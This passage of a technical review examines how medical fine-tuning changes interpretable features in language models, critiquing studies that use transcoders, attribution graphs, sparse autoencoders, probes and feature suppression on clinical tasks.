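Freezing attention gave better results than training all the weights, but the gain in accuracy over the base model was only 1.48 percentage points. The paper gives no confidence intervals. On a test with 1,000 questions, a score near 50% would have a standard error of 1.6 points, so a gain of this size could easily be due to chance. The larger gain in BERTScore could partly come from learning to match the wording of the reference answers.

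### Adapting the transcoders

Training new transcoders for every medical model would take a lot of compute, so Tan and colleagues adapted existing ones from *Gemma Scope*. These cover all 26 layers of the base model, with 16,384 features per layer.

To adapt the transcoders, the researchers first replaced the MLPs with them and trained them on the medical examples used for fine-tuning, with the correct answers as the target. They then trained the transcoders on a sample of text with the usual transcoder loss, so that their outputs would match those of the fine-tuned MLPs.

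The theoretical argument for the first stage comes from research on very wide neural networks. After *t* training steps with learning rate η, such a network's output for an input *x* is approximately

*f*ₜ(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) − η Σₛ *K*(*x*, *X*) (*f*ₛ(*X*) − *Y*),

where the sum runs over the earlier steps, *X* and *Y* are the training inputs and targets, and *K* measures how much learning from one input changes the output for another. In an infinitely wide network, *K* stays fixed during training and depends on the architecture. Two networks with the same *K*, the same initial outputs and the same training data should therefore end up with the same outputs. If an MLP and its transcoder meet these conditions, training both on medical questions should keep them matched.

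The proof by Tan and colleagues assumes infinitely wide networks, and they acknowledge that real networks are not. It also assumes that the MLP and the transcoder have the same architecture, both use ReLU, and start with the same outputs. But according to *Gemma 2* (2024), the model's MLPs use GeGLU, which multiplies two signals together, and the *Gemma Scope* transcoders use JumpReLU, which sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero. The initial outputs also differ, because a transcoder only approximates its MLP. The argument makes the method plausible, but tests are needed to show that it works.

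This matters because the first stage trains the transcoders to produce correct diagnoses, not to copy the fine-tuned model. They could learn a different route from symptoms to HIV than the model's, and the second stage might not fully replace it. A graph could then show reasoning that the fine-tuned model doesn't use.

Tan and colleagues report that the adaptation took 1 million tokens and 0.2 hours on an H100 GPU, compared with about 1 billion tokens and 210 hours for training from scratch, which they describe as a more than 1,000-fold improvement. However, the 210 hours match an estimate by Ameisen and colleagues for a much larger tool, a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features that can each write to every later layer. The adapted set has about 426,000 features that each write to only one layer. Scaling the estimate by the number of parameters gives about 6 hours, so the saving in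 computing time is probably closer to 30-fold. This saving also depends on already having the base transcoders, which *Gemma Scope* trained on 4 billion tokens.

### Base transcoders in the fine-tuned model

Tan and colleagues also tried the base model's transcoders in the fine-tuned model without adapting them. With the transcoders in place, the model's top prediction almost never matched that of the fine-tuned model alone. The researchers concluded that unadapted transcoders would give misleading graphs, although sparse autoencoders had transferred well between the base and chat versions of other Gemma 2 models.

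This result may be due more to the transcoders than to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed only the MLPs, and the test replaced every MLP, so the combined model is identical to the base model with the same transcoders in place of its MLPs. If the transcoders imitated the base MLPs well, the combined model would behave like the base model. In that case, since the combined model almost never matched the fine-tuned model, the base model should almost never match it either.

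Such a large difference between the base and fine-tuned models seems unlikely. The mathematics model that Hu and colleagues studied matched its reasoning version on about 61% of tokens, even though the reasoning version was trained on 800,000 examples. Agreement could be much lower if Tan and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer, because fine-tuning can change the format of answers.

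Compounding errors are a more likely explanation. If replacing one layer preserved the top prediction 90% of the time, and the layers were independent, replacing all 26 would preserve it only 6% of the time. The Gemma transcoders may also be fairly poor imitations of the MLPs. *Gemma Scope* found that they increased the base model's prediction loss more than autoencoders trained on the MLPs' outputs did, and suggested that the MLPs' gated design might be one reason.

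The paper lacks a control that compares the base Gemma model with and without its own transcoders. It instead takes its base-model results from Ameisen and colleagues, who used an 18-layer Anthropic model. Their best cross-layer transcoder matched that model's prediction on 50% of test prompts, after they excluded tokens that the model predicted wrongly or with high confidence. Tan and colleagues report that their adapted transcoders did about as well as, or better than, comparable ones trained from scratch on the Anthropic model, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the models and test texts differ.

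### Which diseases changed most

Before examining individual features, Tan and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the hidden states for eight diseases. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the hidden states at each layer to the two directions with the most variation. They then compared each prompt's position in the base and fine-tuned models.

The shifts were relatively small for diabetes and cancer and larger for HIV, migraine and psoriasis. The authors suggest that the base model needed to change less for common diseases because it had already seen plenty of text about them. This is plausible, but they don't report how often each disease appears in the original training data, and HIV is also widely written about. The number of examples of each disease in the fine-tuning data could also explain the differences.

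The size of a shift doesn't show whether a concept became stronger or weaker. A clearer HIV category, a weaker one and a new style of answer could all move the hidden states by the same distance. The paper also describes the measure in two different ways. Its formula first averages the positions over all layers, but the caption to the results describes an average of absolute shifts along the first direction. If one layer moved by +3 and another by −3, the formula would give 0, but the average of absolute shifts would be 3.

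### More medical features

Tan and colleagues next sorted the transcoder features into four types:

- Input-related features respond to the words of the prompt and appear mostly in early layers.
- Correct-reasoning features lie on paths to the right diagnosis.
- Wrong-reasoning features contribute to mistaken paths.
- Non-medical features have no medical meaning.

A trained classifier identified the input-related and non-medical features on 1,000 diagnostic questions. The researchers labelled the two kinds of reasoning features by hand, using attribution graphs for ten selected examples.

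In both models, medical features were most active in layers 1 to 8 and 20 to 25, and less active in between. Fine-tuning increased their activity overall, most clearly in layers 7 to 9, 16 and 19 to 23. The fine-tuned model had more input-related and correct-reasoning features, and fewer non-medical and wrong-reasoning ones.

The increase in input-related features fits the hypothesis best, because the words of a diagnostic question include the patient's symptoms. But they also include age, sex and medical history, and the results don't separate these from symptoms.

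The labels for correct and wrong reasoning partly depend on the model's answer. A tuberculosis feature counts as wrong reasoning when the patient has HIV, but would count as correct if the patient had tuberculosis. If the fine-tuned model gets more of the ten examples right, more of its features will probably lie on correct paths, even if it represents every disease as it did before.

A more serious problem is that the researchers analysed the base model with transcoders trained on general text and the fine-tuned model with transcoders adapted to medical questions. The adaptation alone could have made more features medical, just as O'Neill and colleagues' medical dictionaries had more features for diseases and anatomy than general dictionaries did. The researchers could test this by adapting the base model's transcoders to the same medical questions and counting the medical features again.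 If the number rose by as much as before, fine-tuning would not be the cause.

Feature labels can also be too vague to test the hypothesis. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, has two automatically written labels for one feature from the last layer of the base transcoders. One describes mentions of people with diseases and medical symptoms, and the other is "medical, patients". This feature could count as medical in Tan and colleagues' analysis, but it does not represent a particular category or symptom.

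### The HIV case

The clearest evidence about categories comes from a patient whose symptoms include fever, weight loss and thrush, a yeast infection that often affects the mouth. Fever and weight loss occur in many diseases, including tuberculosis, but thrush in an adult who is losing weight more strongly suggests a weakened immune system, which makes HIV more likely.

The base model's graph contained two kinds of paths. Features for the symptoms connected directly to HIV, which Tan and colleagues call pattern matching. A longer path led in a different direction:

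fever → flu → pneumococcal infection → tuberculosis.

The first steps make some sense, since fever is typical of flu, and flu can lead to pneumococcal pneumonia. But a different bacterium causes tuberculosis, so the last step is wrong. The model gave this path more weight than the direct links to HIV and made the wrong diagnosis.

After fine-tuning, the main path was

viruses and pathogens → opportunistic infections → immune deficiency → HIV.

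Opportunistic infections mainly affect people with weakened immunity, and thrush can be one. The path therefore goes from the type of infection to the immune problem that allowed it, and then to the cause of that problem. HIV became the model's most confident prediction.

The intermediate steps changed from specific diseases to broad groups, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts for categories. The broadest group probably did little to distinguish HIV from tuberculosis, since both are infections in the same ICD chapter. Immune deficiency is more informative because it explains the thrush and points more strongly to HIV. A category broader than a single disease but narrower than an ICD chapter may have mattered most.

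However, "Viruses and Pathogens" may look broad because the researchers grouped several features into one supernode. Some of these features may represent specific infections, and the base model may have had similar features that the researchers did not group. Comparing the total contribution of the same features in both graphs would show whether the category became more influential, if the features kept their meanings during fine-tuning.

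Tan and colleagues describe the change as a move from superficial pattern matching towards genuine causal understanding, which is a stronger claim than the graphs support. The base model already used multi-step reasoning, but this reached the wrong disease, while its direct links pointed to the right one. In another example, about diabetes, the base model diagnosed correctly, mainly through direct links. Longer paths therefore aren't necessarily better. The arrows also show influence between features, not medical causes. For example, HIV causes immune deficiency, but the arrow in the graph runs from immune deficiency to HIV.

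The number of steps also depends on the type of transcoder. For one question about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues found an average path length of 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer, the type that Tan and colleagues used. One path in the per-layer graph had seven steps, all of them features for Copenhagen. The steps in the HIV graph have different labels, so they aren't simple repetitions, but the arrows make the distinction between direct and multi-step reasoning look sharper than it is.

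The HIV case is also one where fine-tuning corrected a mistake, so we would expect a better path there. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.48 percentage points, so if fine-tuning corrected 10% of the answers, for example, it must also have changed about 8.5% from right to wrong. Graphs for the answers that became wrong might show broad categories leading the model away from the right disease. A fair test would compare randomly chosen cases of corrected and newly wrong answers, and have people label the features without knowing which model they came from.

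### Testing a pathway

Researchers can check a path by changing a feature in the original model and seeing whether later features and the answer respond as the graph predicts. Tan and colleagues report no such test for the HIV case.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had to suggest another symptom for a doctor to ask about. The model's graph connected the patient's findings to preeclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure condition in pregnancy, and connected preeclampsia to visual disturbances, one of its symptoms. When researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's leading suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a sign of a biliary system disorder, its alternative diagnosis. The test therefore showed that the diagnosis influenced the model's choice of question.

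Longer paths most need this kind of check. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the influence their graphs predicted and the measured effect of removing a feature, but their replacement models became less accurate several layers after a change. Direct effects between neighbouring features are almost guaranteed to match the graph, because both come from the same fixed connections, so the informative test is whether the effect continues through the later steps.

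For the HIV case, researchers could suppress the opportunistic-infection features in the fine-tuned model and measure the activity of the immune-deficiency features and the probability assigned to HIV. If both fell, and suppressing equally active features unrelated to immunity had little effect, the model would be using the category of opportunistic infection to make its diagnosis. Repeating the test in the base model would show whether fine-tuning had created that dependence or only strengthened it.

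## Feature changes in fine-tuning outside medicine

Features also change when a model is fine-tuned on arithmetic, tool use or false facts about baking, so some of the changes in medical models may have little to do with medicine. Studies of these other kinds of fine-tuning show how much change to expect from fine-tuning in general. They also suggest that a symptom feature may get stronger simply because training pushed the model towards medical content on every input.

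### Strengthening existing mechanisms

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) is an important source of the idea that fine-tuning mostly improves what a model already does. The researchers compared Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it, one on conversations and two on arithmetic. Each model read a list such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and had to recall what a box contained. The arithmetic models got 82% right, compared with 66% for Llama-7B, although their training had nothing to do with boxes.

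The researchers found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that matched the full model's accuracy with all other heads disabled. In the arithmetic models, the same 72 heads reached 72% to 73% accuracy, nearly nine-tenths of what the full models achieved, while random sets of heads scored almost zero. A new search in the arithmetic models found groups of 175 heads that included most of the original 72 and performed the same functions. When the researchers copied the output of an arithmetic model's object-retrieving heads into Llama-7B, Llama-7B's accuracy rose to that of the arithmetic model.

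This fits one half of the hypothesis, because a chest-pain feature could strengthen without being new, but it implies nothing about categories. Prakash and colleagues caution that they studied only one task. They chose one on which fine-tuning had helped, so they were unlikely to find a weakened mechanism.

### Four tasks in one small model

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured feature changes directly. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, each on a different task. Chopra then compared hidden states before and after training, both directly and through Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries trained on the original model. The table gives the average cosine similarities at the end of training, using the largest dictionary, with 262,144 features:

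| Task | Training examples | Hidden states, layer 7 | Hidden states, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

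The lowest figure is 0.509 in the paper's introduction but 0.557 in its results table. In the three longer runs, more than half of the drop in feature similarity at layer 22 happened within the first 400 examples, so a medical dataset of a few hundred examples could easily change many features.

Chopra concludes that meaning changes greatly even though the hidden states stay similar. But their cosine similarity can also be high because all hidden states have a large part in common. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a vector of length 3 that all tokens share and, at right angles to it, a vector of length 1 for the token's own content. If the token's own vector after fine-tuning has the same length but a similarity of only 0.6 to the original, the overall similarity is still (9 + 0.6)/10 = 0.96. The dictionary's encoder first subtracts a constant vector, which may remove much of the shared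 part. If so, the features would measure the change more accurately than the cosine similarity of the hidden states.

Chopra calculated the difference between the two models' hidden states for each token, subtracted the average difference, and used principal component analysis to find the main directions of the remaining variation. One direction accounted for 68% to 89% of this variation at layer 7, but at most 33% at layer 22. Chopra then moved the original model's hidden states along each main direction by one standard deviation and recorded which features switched on or off. For each unusually disruptive direction, GPT-5.4 mini sorted the ten features that switched most often into seven groups by their Neuronpedia descriptions.

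Many of these features had no obvious connection to the task. At layer 22, computer code features were the largest group on both the school mathematics task (5 of 20) and the sentence judgement task (4 of 10). At layer 7, half of the features on the mathematics task were "collateral", meaning they concerned trivia or other unrelated subjects. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning disrupts features well beyond its target.

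That may be right, but the numbers are small and lack a baseline. If a quarter of the features that switch easily concern code, we would expect about 5 out of 20 by chance. Moving the hidden states in random directions would provide a baseline. Also, these features switched in a simulation, and they may differ from the ones that changed in the fine-tuned models.

Chopra also reports that safety training affects early layers most, because 30 features switched at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But the method always counts ten features per direction, so these counts show only that three directions stood out at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarities in the table show that safety training, like every other task, changed layer 22 more than layer 7.

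The groups can't test the medical hypothesis either. Chopra told GPT-5.4 mini to label a feature "collateral" if it seemed unrelated to an assistant's abilities, so features for circulatory disease and chest pain would probably both get that label. The collateral share also depends on the size of the dictionary. For tool calls at layer 22, it was 42.5% with the smallest dictionary and 12% with the largest. Chopra preferred the largest because it seemed to separate concepts better, but *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found that features in wider Gemma Scope dictionaries respond less reliably to similar texts.

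### Does a frozen dictionary show a genuine shift?

Chopra assumes that any change in a frozen dictionary's output reflects a genuine shift in the model. The hidden states must have changed, but the dictionary may also no longer fit them. Chopra doesn't report how well the dictionaries reconstructed the fine-tuned models' hidden states.

In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly a dictionary goes out of date. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five generations, each time on about 5 million tokens written by the previous generation of the same model. As a control, they trained a second series of models on the same amount of real text. By the fifth generation, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

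The original dictionaries fitted the self-trained models progressively worse than they fitted the controls. In Gemma, the gap was small at layer 5, moderate at layer 12 and large at layer 19. Training the dictionaries further on each new model removed most of the reconstruction gap, so much of the apparent damage came from outdated dictionaries.

The researchers explain this with a simplified linear dictionary that can use only *k* directions. Let *P*₀ be the projection onto the directions that were best for the original model, *P*ₜ the projection onto those that are best after *t* generations, and Σₜ the covariance of the current hidden states. The extra error from keeping the old dictionary is

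*S*ₜ = tr[(*P*ₜ − *P*₀) Σₜ].

If the hidden states become more variable by the same amount in every direction, the best directions stay the same and the extra error is zero. The extra error grows when the important directions rotate.

Updating the dictionary did not always restore the individual features. Gupte and colleagues trained probes on 35 classification tasks, using either all of a dictionary's features or only the best one, two or five. In Pythia, probes using all the features did about as well as in the control, but probes using only a few did worse, even after the update. The information remained but was spread over more features. Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind.

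A spread like this could look like a weaker medical category, as a rotated concept direction can. If a respiratory feature with a value of 2 split into two features at right angles, each with a value of 1.41, no information would be lost, but a researcher who followed only one of them would report a 29% drop.

### Common and rare features

None of this shows whether broad or specific features weaken first. The 35 tasks covered fairly broad categories, such as occupations, languages and news topics, and included no matching set of specific concepts. Gupte and colleagues cite earlier research in which self-trained models lost rare content from their output. If features behaved the same way, those for specific symptoms would probably weaken before those for broad categories, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

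Research on pruning, which makes a model smaller by removing weights, suggests the opposite. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) divided features into five groups by how often they fired and measured how many in each group survived. In 11 of 17 experiments, the survival rate fell steadily from the rarest group to the most common. The paper suggests that common features are more vulnerable because they encode generic information and share more of their weights with other features.

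Pruning doesn't train a model towards anything, so its effects may differ from those of fine-tuning. A rare feature also isn't necessarily a specific one. In general text, features for circulatory disease and chest pain are both rare compared with features for grammar, so they could easily fall into the same rarity group.

### A constant push towards the training topic

The simpler explanation for a stronger symptom feature comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models with narrow fine-tuning, such as models trained on harmful medical advice, false baking tips or a false story about the approval of a drug for ALS, a motor neurone disease. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference between their hidden states at each of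 the first five tokens:

**b** = mean(**h** after fine-tuning − **h** before).

When the researchers translated this average, **b**, into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words related to the training topic, depending on the model. This suggests that fine-tuning also affected irrelevant inputs, since the average should otherwise contain little information about the training data. Adding a multiple of **b** to the hidden states made the models write text that resembled their training data.

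The researchers then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it what each model had learned. With up to five questions to the models, the agent identified at least the general topic for 91% of them. An agent with 50 questions but without the results did so for 39%.

The likely cause is that every training example has the same topic, so a model can reduce its prediction loss by favouring that topic in every context. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's hidden states along **b** with the original model's. Predictions of the training data got worse in all three models. Predictions of general text improved in the Qwen and Llama models, which suggests that the push was a form of overfitting. The result for Gemma was unclear.

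Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned a single layer of Gemma 3 12B with LoRA. They examined what the adapter added to the hidden states on a training example and on a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and found that the additions lay along nearly the same line in both texts. On several tasks, a single trained vector worked at least as well as the adapter.

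In medicine, a constant push could raise the average activation of a symptom feature without making the model any better at detecting the symptom. Here is an invented example with 100 prompts, in which a chest-pain feature has the same change score, +0.50, for three different reasons:

| Activation of the chest-pain feature (invented) | Before | Constant push | Push on all medical prompts | Specific strengthening |
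|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts with chest pain | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 30 other medical prompts | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 50 unrelated prompts | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over 100 prompts | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the last column, the feature separates chest pain from other complaints more clearly than before. In the two columns before it, the difference between chest pain and other medical prompts is still 2.0. The same push could also point away from the circulatory disease direction and lower that category on every prompt, in which case a single vector could produce the whole proposed pattern.

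The middle case may be the most realistic. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examined models trained to keep a particular word secret, and found that fine-tuning shifted hidden states roughly three to five times as much on prompts from the training topic as on neutral prompts. Researchers therefore need to compare chest-pain prompts with medical prompts that don't involve chest pain, as well as with recipes, and check that the feature rises more on the chest-pain prompts.

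Few of the medical results include such a check. Ciaperoni and colleagues studied a model trained on harmful advice much like that in Minder and colleagues' study. They measured feature changes only on medical prompts, so the stronger feature for diet and long-term risk could reflect a general shift towards that kind of advice. Chopra's list of features has the opposite limitation, because subtracting the average difference removes any constant shift before the analysis begins.

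### Mixing in other data

If the push comes from a shared topic, adding unrelated text to the training data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three small models on 40,000 documents about a false fact, mixed with up to 80,000 samples of general web text. Even 4,000 samples clearly reduced the push. When the amounts were equal, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. With twice as much general text as false-fact documents, steering with **b** produced little more training-like text than no steering.

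The models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so some of the reduction may reflect weaker learning. In models trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, adding ordinary conversations weakened the push but did not remove it, and the harmful behaviour mostly remained. *Diff Mining* (2026) also found that, at every mixture tested, comparing the models' next-token scores revealed more words from the training topic than comparing their hidden states. A push that seems to have disappeared from the hidden states may still affect the output.

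For medical datasets, variety seems to matter more than size. Training on fewer documents weakened the push, but the models also learned the false facts less well. Small medical datasets are a concern mainly because they often contain one kind of text, such as short answers to patients, or cover a single specialty. Minder and colleagues found almost no push in a vision-language model trained on a more varied set of biomedical image questions. A constant push is therefore more likely to explain changes in a model trained only on harmful advice than changes in MedGemma or Aloe Beta, whose training also included general material.

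## Whether altered concepts alter clinical answers

A change in a medical feature matters to patients only if it changes the model's answers. Features and answers can each change without the other. II-Medical-8B, for example, gave the same letter for almost every discharge summary, although Vaidyanathan and colleagues could still read the correct disease chapter from its hidden states.

### The same cases in two formats

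In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format of an answer affects triage scores. They gave 60 patient cases to the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B and 12B and to Qwen3-8B. They did not fine-tune the models and varied only the prompt.

Each case had a structured version and one in a patient's own words. The models either wrote a free answer or chose one of four letters, which stood for monitoring at home, seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency room. The case text was identical for both answer formats, and the multiple-choice prompt added 50 to 60 tokens after it. Two other language models assigned each free answer to one of the same four levels of care.

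These results are for cases described in the patient's own words. For the middle column, the researchers tried all 23 other ways of assigning the letters to the options.

| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, letters reassigned | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 69.8% | 71.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 76.3% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 75.4% | 68.3% |

Answering in free text instead of choosing a lettered option helped the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, and hurt the other two, though the difference for Qwen could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). Gemma got 14 cases right only in free text. In 13 of them, its lettered answer was to wait a few weeks when the patient needed to see a doctor within two days. Reassigning the letters removed most of the gap between Gemma's two scores, so its low score with lettered options came largely from how the letters and options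 happened to be paired.

### What the features showed

The researchers selected three features per layer that responded much more strongly to medical prompts than to others. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen, each feature had to fire on at least 70% of the medical prompts and at most 10% of the others. These features detect medical text in general, not a particular category or symptom. For each one, the researchers compared the highest activation in the two formats:

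difference = |*a*_choice − *a*_free| / ½(*a*_choice + *a*_free).

The result is 0 if the activations are equal and 2 if the feature fires in only one format. In a late layer, the medical features averaged 0.002 to 0.004 in the three models, compared with 0.12 to 0.28 for random features of similar strength.

The order of the prompt largely guaranteed this stability. These models process text from left to right, so answer options that come after the case can't alter the hidden states of the case. The medical features peaked inside the case text at least 98% of the time, and when Fraile Navarro and colleagues compared only that text, the random features were just as stable. The result shows that the medical features respond to the case and not to the answer options, but the test could not have detected a change in how the models process the case. Detecting that would require putting the answer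 instructions before the case.

The most active features did differ between formats at the last token before the answer. The researchers compared the top 20 in each format, using the same overlap measure as Galichin and colleagues. The overlap was almost zero in both Gemma models and 0.32 in Qwen. Most of the features found only in the multiple-choice top 20 had been most active on the instructions or options, and the three medical features were inactive.

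A probe also tested whether the hidden states contained information about urgency, by predicting whether emergency care was an acceptable answer:

| AUC of the urgency probe | Case text, multiple choice | Case text, free text | Last token, multiple choice | Last token, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.962 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.485 |

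Urgency was harder to read at the last token in both formats, so this drop can't by itself explain why the scores differ. The Qwen result also shows that a probe can miss information the model uses. The probe did no better than chance at the last token, yet the model then chose an acceptable option 75% of the time. Later layers could have retrieved the information from the case text, or it could have been in the roughly one-third of the hidden state that the dictionary failed to rebuild.

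The causal tests were inconclusive. Fraile Navarro and colleagues removed the three features in Gemma 3 4B most closely aligned with the multiple-choice format, and separately steered the model away from that format. At most two of the 60 answers changed. But removing the features altered the hidden states by only 0.4% of their length on average, and the strongest steering by 6.7%, so the interventions may have been too weak. They plan to use activation patching next.

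In this study, Gemma 3 4B gained almost 15 points when the letters were reassigned, with no change to its weights. In *Beyond Endpoint Gains*, MedGemma 4B outscored the same Gemma model by 8.4 points. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but medical fine-tuning could plausibly add several points by improving how a model handles exam questions, without changing how it represents any disease. A benchmark gain is better evidence of a change in concepts if it persists in free-text answers and when the options are reordered, and if the researchers also measure the concepts directly.

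### Changing features without changing answers

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a model's triage mistakes by changing its features. They gave 400 patient messages to Qwen 2.5 7B, 144 of which described a hazard such as a cardiac emergency or a dangerous drug interaction. The model flagged 65 of the hazards (45%) in free text. A probe on its hidden states separated hazardous messages from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.98.

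The researchers' figure of a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions overstates the precision of the comparison, because AUC and the share of hazards found are different measures. The probe may also have relied on writing style, since a doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless messages came from real patients. Classifying messages by source alone would give an AUC of about 0.83.

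To help a model catch hazards it had missed, Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They then set the top 20 features to their average level in the hazards the model had caught, or to twice that level. Neither change corrected any of the 79 misses or disrupted any of the 65 correct detections.

A weak dictionary could partly explain this. It was trained on only about 63,000 tokens and had 1,455 features active at once, so any 20 of them probably contributed little. Changing the whole hidden state had more effect. A strong push along the direction from missed to detected hazards corrected 19 misses but disrupted 4 correct detections. Ciaperoni and colleagues likewise recovered much of the lost urgent-care advice by patching entire hidden states. Changes in a few named features therefore shouldn't be taken to explain a change in advice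 until someone has tested those features.

### Suppressing features during fine-tuning

Features may matter more if the model can adapt to changes in them. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) used a method called CAST to remove unwanted features from a model during training. The model was trained to predict from an intensive-care patient's discharge note whether the patient would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. A model can score well on this task by relying on a note's layout, which may reflect how a hospital documents its patients more than how ill they are.

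They used two models that classify text but don't write answers, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer. The method has three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on the model's hidden states at one layer, using 200,000 clinical notes.
2. Show Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the ten passages that most strongly activate each feature, and have it describe the feature and judge whether it relates to mortality. Repeat this three times. A feature joins the suppression set *A* only if all three runs label it an artifact of formatting or de-identification and unrelated to mortality.
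3. Freeze the model up to that layer, subtract the features in *A* from every hidden state, and train the later layers on the result:

**h̃** = **h** − Σ *f*ⱼ**d**ⱼ, summed over the features *j* in *A*.

The method subtracts the unwanted features from the hidden state instead of replacing the state with the dictionary's version, so anything the dictionary failed to capture stays unchanged. The suppressed features responded to things like line breaks, list separators and the placeholders that replace patients' names and dates. Requiring all three labels to agree filters out unstable ones, but the same model produces all three, so a mistake it makes consistently would remain.

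Mu and Chen trained on notes from MIMIC-IV, in which about 3.7% of the patients died within 30 days. They then tested the same models on the older MIMIC-III notes without further training. These are the AUCs with a standard autoencoder that keeps the 64 strongest features:

| Model and layer | MIMIC-IV, ordinary fine-tuning | MIMIC-IV, CAST | MIMIC-III, ordinary fine-tuning | MIMIC-III, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
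| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.843 | 0.803 | 0.828 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.858 | 0.826 | 0.842 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.852 | 0.850 | 0.843 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.848 | 0.853 |

The gains are mostly small. Mu and Chen also tested Matryoshka autoencoders, and across both designs the AUC on MIMIC-IV rose significantly in four of eight comparisons. F1 rose by up to 0.12 when every model used a cutoff of 0.5, but none of the eight F1 gains was significant when each model used the cutoff that worked best on separate validation data. Most of the improvement in F1 therefore seems to come from risk estimates that suit the 0.5 cutoff better. Deleting the artifacts from the text did almost as well in one setting, with an AUC of 0.855 for ClinicalBERT at layer 11, but was less consistent elsewhere.

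The results don't show whether the method helps at a new hospital. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same hospital, and 120,000 of the notes used to train the autoencoders were from MIMIC-III.

The model was frozen up to the layer where CAST acted, so the clinical features at that layer did not change. The subtraction could still have removed some clinical content wherever a formatting feature's direction overlapped with a clinical concept's. The later layers may have learned to use the clinical features differently, but Mu and Chen did not compare those layers before and after training.

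Suppressing features related to mortality at layer 11 of ClinicalBERT made its predictions worse, while suppressing the same number of artifact features improved them. Altering features can evidently change a clinical prediction even when the rest of the model is trained with the change in place. Researchers could use the same design to test how much a medical model depends on categories and symptoms. They would suppress category features in one training run and equally active symptom features in another, then compare the losses.

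Such a test would need better feature labels. In the main results, one of the features that most increased the predicted risk is labeled "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease. The appendix describes the same feature more broadly, as the appearance or worsening of symptoms in general, not limited to one disease or organ system. Its example passage mentions fever, worsening pain and drainage.

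### Training on one specialty

If medical fine-tuning teaches a model specific facts, training it on heart questions should improve its answers to heart questions most. Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?* with exam questions sorted by medical specialty. GPT-3.5 assigned the specialties by majority vote over five prompts, and a medical expert judged 90.8% of a sample of these labels correct.

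The researchers fine-tuned eight models with LoRA on one specialty at a time and tested each fine-tuned model on all six specialties: cardiology, gastroenterology, infectious diseases, neurology, obstetrics and paediatrics. The overlap in specialist terms between training and test questions averaged 63% within a specialty and 33% across specialties.

Averaging the published accuracies over the six test sets gives:

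| Accuracy (%) | Before fine-tuning | Trained on the tested specialty | Trained on another specialty | Trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.6 | 33.3 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39.9 | 35.3 | 34.2 | 43.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 38.0 | 43.1 | 42.6 | 50.7 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 38.5 | 49.8 | 45.5 | 50.0 |
| Mistral v0.2 | 46.6 | 48.7 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.7 | 63.5 | 63.7 | 69.0 |
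| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5 | 71.3 | 71.6 | 75.1 |
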